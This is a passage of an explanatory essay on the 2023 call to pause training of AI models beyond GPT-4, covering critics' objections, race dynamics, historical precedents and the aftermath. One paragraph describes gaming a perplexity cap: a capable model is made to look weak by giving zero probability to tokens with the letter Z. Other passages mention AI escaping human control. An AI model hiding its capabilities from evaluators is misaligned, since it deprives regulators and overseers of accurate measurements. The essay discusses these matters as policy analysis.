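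Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He considers the score an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the score takes no account of reinforcement learning, and he argued that it has drawbacks as a basis for a limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that a cap would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own problems in making models behave as people intend, and that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. The push towards reinforcement learning is probably the more serious problem, since o3 shows how much a lab can gain that way without improving its score.

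Labs could also game a perplexity score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing one, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, which makes it look weak. Auditors would notice that trick, but a lab could also train towards a goal other than predicting the next token, or split text into tokens in an unusual way, and then it might be unclear whether the lab was cheating.

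Like Kaplan, Larsen and colleagues worry that under a cap, researchers would go on finding better training methods that labs could not yet use at full scale. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. A six-month pause in 2023 would have created the same problem on a smaller scale. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, as one part of a broader standard with an outside adjudicator, because the later burst of progress does net harm only if it outweighs the time gained.

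## Why did critics say that even a narrow pause would fail?

Even if FLI had set a threshold that every lab understood, so that only a few companies had to stop, several prominent people would still have opposed the pause. ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (11 April 2023) lists four: Yann LeCun of Meta; Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI; Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates; and former Google head Eric Schmidt.

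### Is a training run research?

LeCun and Ng discussed the letter on YouTube in early April. The transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, shows that they understood its scope, since Ng introduced it as a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. LeCun called the proposal "a new wave of obscurantism". He was happy for governments to regulate products that reach the public, but he saw no point in regulating research and development. He thought such regulation would only reduce the knowledge that people could use to make AI better and safer.

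Critics had a better objection than the one Russell usually answered, which was that nobody knows what a model larger than GPT-4 can do until somebody trains one. Exempting smaller models doesn't help a scientist studying what happens at a larger scale.

LeCun weakened his own case later in the conversation. He said that with GPT-4 "we're not talking about research and development" but about product development. OpenAI had become something like a contract lab for Microsoft, and it no longer revealed how its models worked. FLI wanted to delay OpenAI's next model most of all. LeCun also thought that nobody would reach human-level intelligence just by scaling up models of this kind, so in his view six months without larger ones would have done little harm to science. He could still argue that regulators should wait until a company wants to release a product.

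When an audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea, LeCun said that a company should stop deploying a product if a small trial revealed real harm. He pointed out that early cars were very unsafe and that people added better brakes and seat belts as they went along. Russell told the World Economic Forum that we don't wait for a driver to kill somebody before we enforce a speed limit. He also thought that nobody might be able to fix a disaster with a more powerful system, because "once you lose control, you don't get it back". And companies had gone well beyond small trials by releasing their models to "hundreds of millions of unsuspecting people".

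Max Tegmark, FLI's president, answered LeCun more directly, arguing that governments do regulate research when the experiment itself is dangerous. He told Albergotti that scientists working to make a bird flu deadlier need careful government oversight long before they have anything to sell. Albergotti objected that a lab leak had killed many people anyway, presumably meaning Covid-19, whose origin is disputed. Tegmark replied that this called for stronger rules.

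The comparison with bird flu works only if a model can do serious damage before it is released. LeCun and Ng thought AI was decades away from being able to escape human control, whereas Russell and Tegmark thought it might be close. This disagreement about timing matters more than whether a training run counts as research.

Some signatories shared LeCun's worry. Two MIT students interviewed Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, for *Why They're Worried*, a study of early signatories (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). He wanted strong regulation of industry but said "it should not inhibit research", and he admitted this was a quandary.

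### Would the labs stop?

Gates told Reuters, "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges" (Rigby, *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won’t ‘solve challenges’*). He didn't understand who could stop, and he questioned whether every country would agree to. Schmidt said that a pause would "simply benefit China" (Fortune, 2023), and he preferred to get everybody together quickly to discuss guardrails. Both men had made their fortunes at companies competing in AI, which is a reason for some suspicion but doesn't make them wrong.

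Suppose two labs each decide whether to pause. In this made-up example, each lab values a joint pause at 3, a joint race at 1, and pausing alone at 0. The outcome then depends on how much a lab gains by racing while its rival pauses.

Suppose a joint pause is worth 3 to each lab, a joint race is worth 1, and pausing alone is worth 0. If racing alone is worth 5, each lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, though both would prefer a joint pause. If racing alone is worth only 2, each lab does best to copy its rival. A lab that thinks its rival will pause with probability p then expects 3p from pausing and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing, so it should pause if p is above one half.

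If a lab would gain a lot by racing while the others pause, only an outside penalty can keep the labs to a pause. If it would gain less, trust may be enough, and a pause that everyone can verify would help to build that trust. The Future of Life Institute assumed something like the second case. It believed that the labs would like a pause but felt pressure to keep up, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. It also argued that nobody "wins" by building a system that may be uncontrollable.

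Two signatories interviewed by Struckman and Kupiec gave different reasons for doubting that AI companies would pause. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause unlikely partly because the companies didn't trust one another to stop. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, thought that developers saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI and wouldn't let a group of researchers stop them. Perilli was probably closer to the truth, since none of the leading labs seems to have offered to pause if the others did.

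Ng also thought that the labs wouldn't stop by themselves. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng (2023) called a pause unworkable "unless governments intervene", and he expected such intervention to do even more damage to competition and innovation. FLI had asked governments to step in if the labs didn't act, so Ng's deeper objection was that a government pause would be bad policy, not that it couldn't happen.

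### What about China?

Russell rejected Schmidt's argument. He complained to the World Economic Forum that people say "but China" as if that settled everything. He said America didn't have to do a bad thing just because China would. China had already announced rules much stricter than anything the United States was likely to produce. They required a model's output to be true, which no developer of a large language model could guarantee.

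That was a reasonable reading of the draft rules in spring 2023. But China's regulators softened the requirement before the rules took effect that August and exempted systems that developers don't offer to the public. Companies could therefore still train larger models in private, which FLI wanted labs to stop doing.

Tegmark relied more on the Chinese government's motives. He told Albergotti that the Communist Party wants to stay in control and is terrified of a Chinese company building a superintelligence. In his account, each government would first restrain its own companies and then negotiate with the others, as the Americans and Soviets did over nuclear weapons. His argument is plausible for superintelligence but less so for a model one step beyond GPT-4, which the Chinese government had more reason to want than to fear.

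The Future of Life Institute said that six months is too short for other countries to catch up. It was probably right about China in 2023. Its answer is weaker for OpenAI's American rivals, who could use the time to reach GPT-4's level, as Spinellis complained. It also depends on the pause ending on time, and Russell had said that six months was not enough. *Pause For Thought*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten about the 2023 debate, calls the chance for bad actors to catch up the biggest disadvantage of a long pause. Russell therefore couldn't rely on the institute's answer to defend the longer pause he wanted.

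### Do the precedents fit?

FLI's main precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Biologists had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that this could create a new disease. They stopped certain experiments in the summer of 1974 and met the following February to agree on rules for resuming most of them. The halt lasted about seven months, close to the length FLI requested, and biotechnology flourished afterwards.

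Russell also cited the ban on human germline editing, which is changing DNA in a way that children inherit. He said it had "pretty much held up". In the best-known exception, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and he went to prison for the experiment.

Ng thought that Asilomar had been right for biology but was a poor guide to AI. Even powerful governments can't shut off an escaped virus, he told LeCun, but they can make a company shut down its servers. That is a good point about a model that stays on its developer's machines, but it doesn't help much once other people have copies. In the same conversation, Ng praised Meta's release of LLaMA, a language model whose parameters had leaked onto the internet a month earlier. His view that AI couldn't plausibly escape for decades also looks much more doubtful in 2026, when models are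 producing groundbreaking mathematics.

A bigger difference is money. In 1974 there was hardly any biotechnology industry. Most researchers were academics who depended on public grants, so the American government could enforce its later guidelines by withholding funds. Labs like OpenAI had commercial backers instead, so Paul Berg's warning about commercial interests suggests that Asilomar would have failed under the conditions of 2023. Germline editing isn't a close match either. Few people stood to make much money from it and many found it repugnant, so banning it required little sacrifice.

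Aviation is a better comparison in this respect because aircraft manufacturers compete fiercely, and regulators still keep a new aircraft out of service until it passes their tests. But regulators don't tell every manufacturer to stop developing larger aircraft for six months. Aviation is good evidence that governments could impose the permanent safety rule Russell wanted, but neither aviation nor Asilomar helps much in judging whether they could halt development in the middle of a commercial race.

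### Would progress jump afterwards?

A pause on training would have had the same catch-up problem that Larsen and colleagues saw in a perplexity limit, since factories would have kept making chips and researchers would have kept developing ideas. Once the pause ended, a lab could have put six months' worth of new chips and ideas into one very large training run. The public would then have faced a bigger jump in capability than usual, and researchers would have had no intermediate models to learn from.

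The jump after a six-month pause would have been modest. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- or fivefold a year, so it would have slightly more than doubled in six months. With the 1.7-fold gain from better methods, the first run after the pause would have been equivalent to using three to four times as much compute as before, still far less than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

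The jump also wouldn't have put AI ahead of where it would have been without a pause, because the labs would have used the same chips and ideas as they arrived. A pause could have put AI ahead only by speeding up research. It might have done so slightly, because researchers who can't train larger models have more reason to improve small ones. Otherwise, the main drawback is that researchers would have lost the chance to study the models in between, though they would have had six more months to study GPT-4.

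A longer pause is riskier. At the same rates, three years of new chips and ideas would be equivalent to increasing compute more than a thousandfold. Companies probably wouldn't keep buying chips that fast if they couldn't use them for training, but the jump could still be very large.

*Pause For Thought* sets out a related argument that the best six months for a pause would come just before somebody builds dangerous AI. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, goes better when researchers have more advanced models to experiment on. This is a serious objection to pausing in March 2023, but it assumes that people will recognise the right moment. Tegmark compared the AI companies to drivers speeding towards a cliff in fog so thick that nobody knows where the edge is. Anyone who agrees with him should prefer pausing too early to pausing too late.

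### Too weak, or the wrong target

Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* that he didn't sign the letter because he thought FLI was asking for too little, though he said a six-month moratorium would be better than none and he respected the people who had signed. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and Yudkowsky thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long.

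Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would cap training compute and lower the cap as methods improved, since a fixed threshold goes out of date. They would also track all sales of GPUs, the chips that labs use for training, and be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, even in a country that hadn't joined the agreement.

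Yudkowsky would not have changed his mind on hearing that the letter covered only systems beyond GPT-4. He was also mainly concerned with large training runs, and he objected to how long the pause would last and who would enforce it. His proposal shows how much force a long pause might require. One commenter on a forum post about the article pointed out that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another replied that neither country had nuclear weapons. A six-month pause at a few companies would not have required such force, which is an advantage of FLI's more modest request.

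Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected for a different reason, which was that the harms of "so-called AI" are "real and present" and come from the people and companies who deploy it. They wrote this in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, after FLI cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, their paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models, in support of the letter. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes their examples, which include exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

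For these critics, the narrow scope made the letter worse. The harms they listed came from systems already in use, and Russell's defence was that the pause left such systems alone. The Future of Life Institute replied that it cared about present harms too and had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against them. That is a fair defence of the institute, and Gebru and her co-authors agreed with some of the letter's other proposals, but the pause itself would have done almost nothing about the harms they listed.

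However, they did not think the race was unstoppable. They wrote that it was "not a preordained path" but a set of decisions driven by profit. On this point they were closer to Russell than to Gates or Schmidt.

### What the signatories expected

Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, along with nearly every early signatory at MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke to 21 people. Their questionnaire had separate questions on whether a moratorium was necessary and whether one would happen.

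None of the signatories interviewed was strongly confident that a pause was realistic, and very few had signed because they thought the letter might lead to one. Perilli didn't believe that anybody who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. The signatories mostly wanted to warn the public, get regulators to act, or give developers an excuse to be careful.

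The sample is small, and people who answer such emails may differ from those who don't. Most of the interviews were in late April and early May. By then it was clear that the labs weren't rushing to pause, which may have affected what people remembered expecting. Even so, the study makes Tegmark's account of his low expectations easier to believe.

### What happened

The labs never agreed to pause. The closest any came was Sam Altman's statement in April 2023, which Russell had cited, that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. But FLI had asked for a verifiable pause by all the key actors, and Altman was describing only his own company's plans. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next large model.

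OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. It released several models stronger than GPT-4 in between, including o3 and GPT-4.5, so the gap is not good evidence of a pause. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought the letter had given companies cover to be cautious and that they had slowed down, though he admitted it was impossible to know.

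Tegmark judged the letter by the debate it started, and was "overwhelmed" by its success. He mentioned Senate hearings, the coming British AI summit, and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. He was more worried by what he called a "disturbing defeatism", the belief that superintelligence is inevitable. FLI had also claimed an early success, saying UNESCO was using the letter to press its member states to act faster on AI ethics.

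All this is strong evidence that the leading labs wouldn't stop in response to an open letter. It is much weaker evidence about whether a government could make them stop, because no government tried to impose a moratorium. Governments can fine companies and control the supply of chips, and the United States had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Gates and Schmidt could reply that governments held back for the same competitive reasons as the labs, and they would probably be right. But a government unwilling to act one year may change its mind later, especially after a serious accident.
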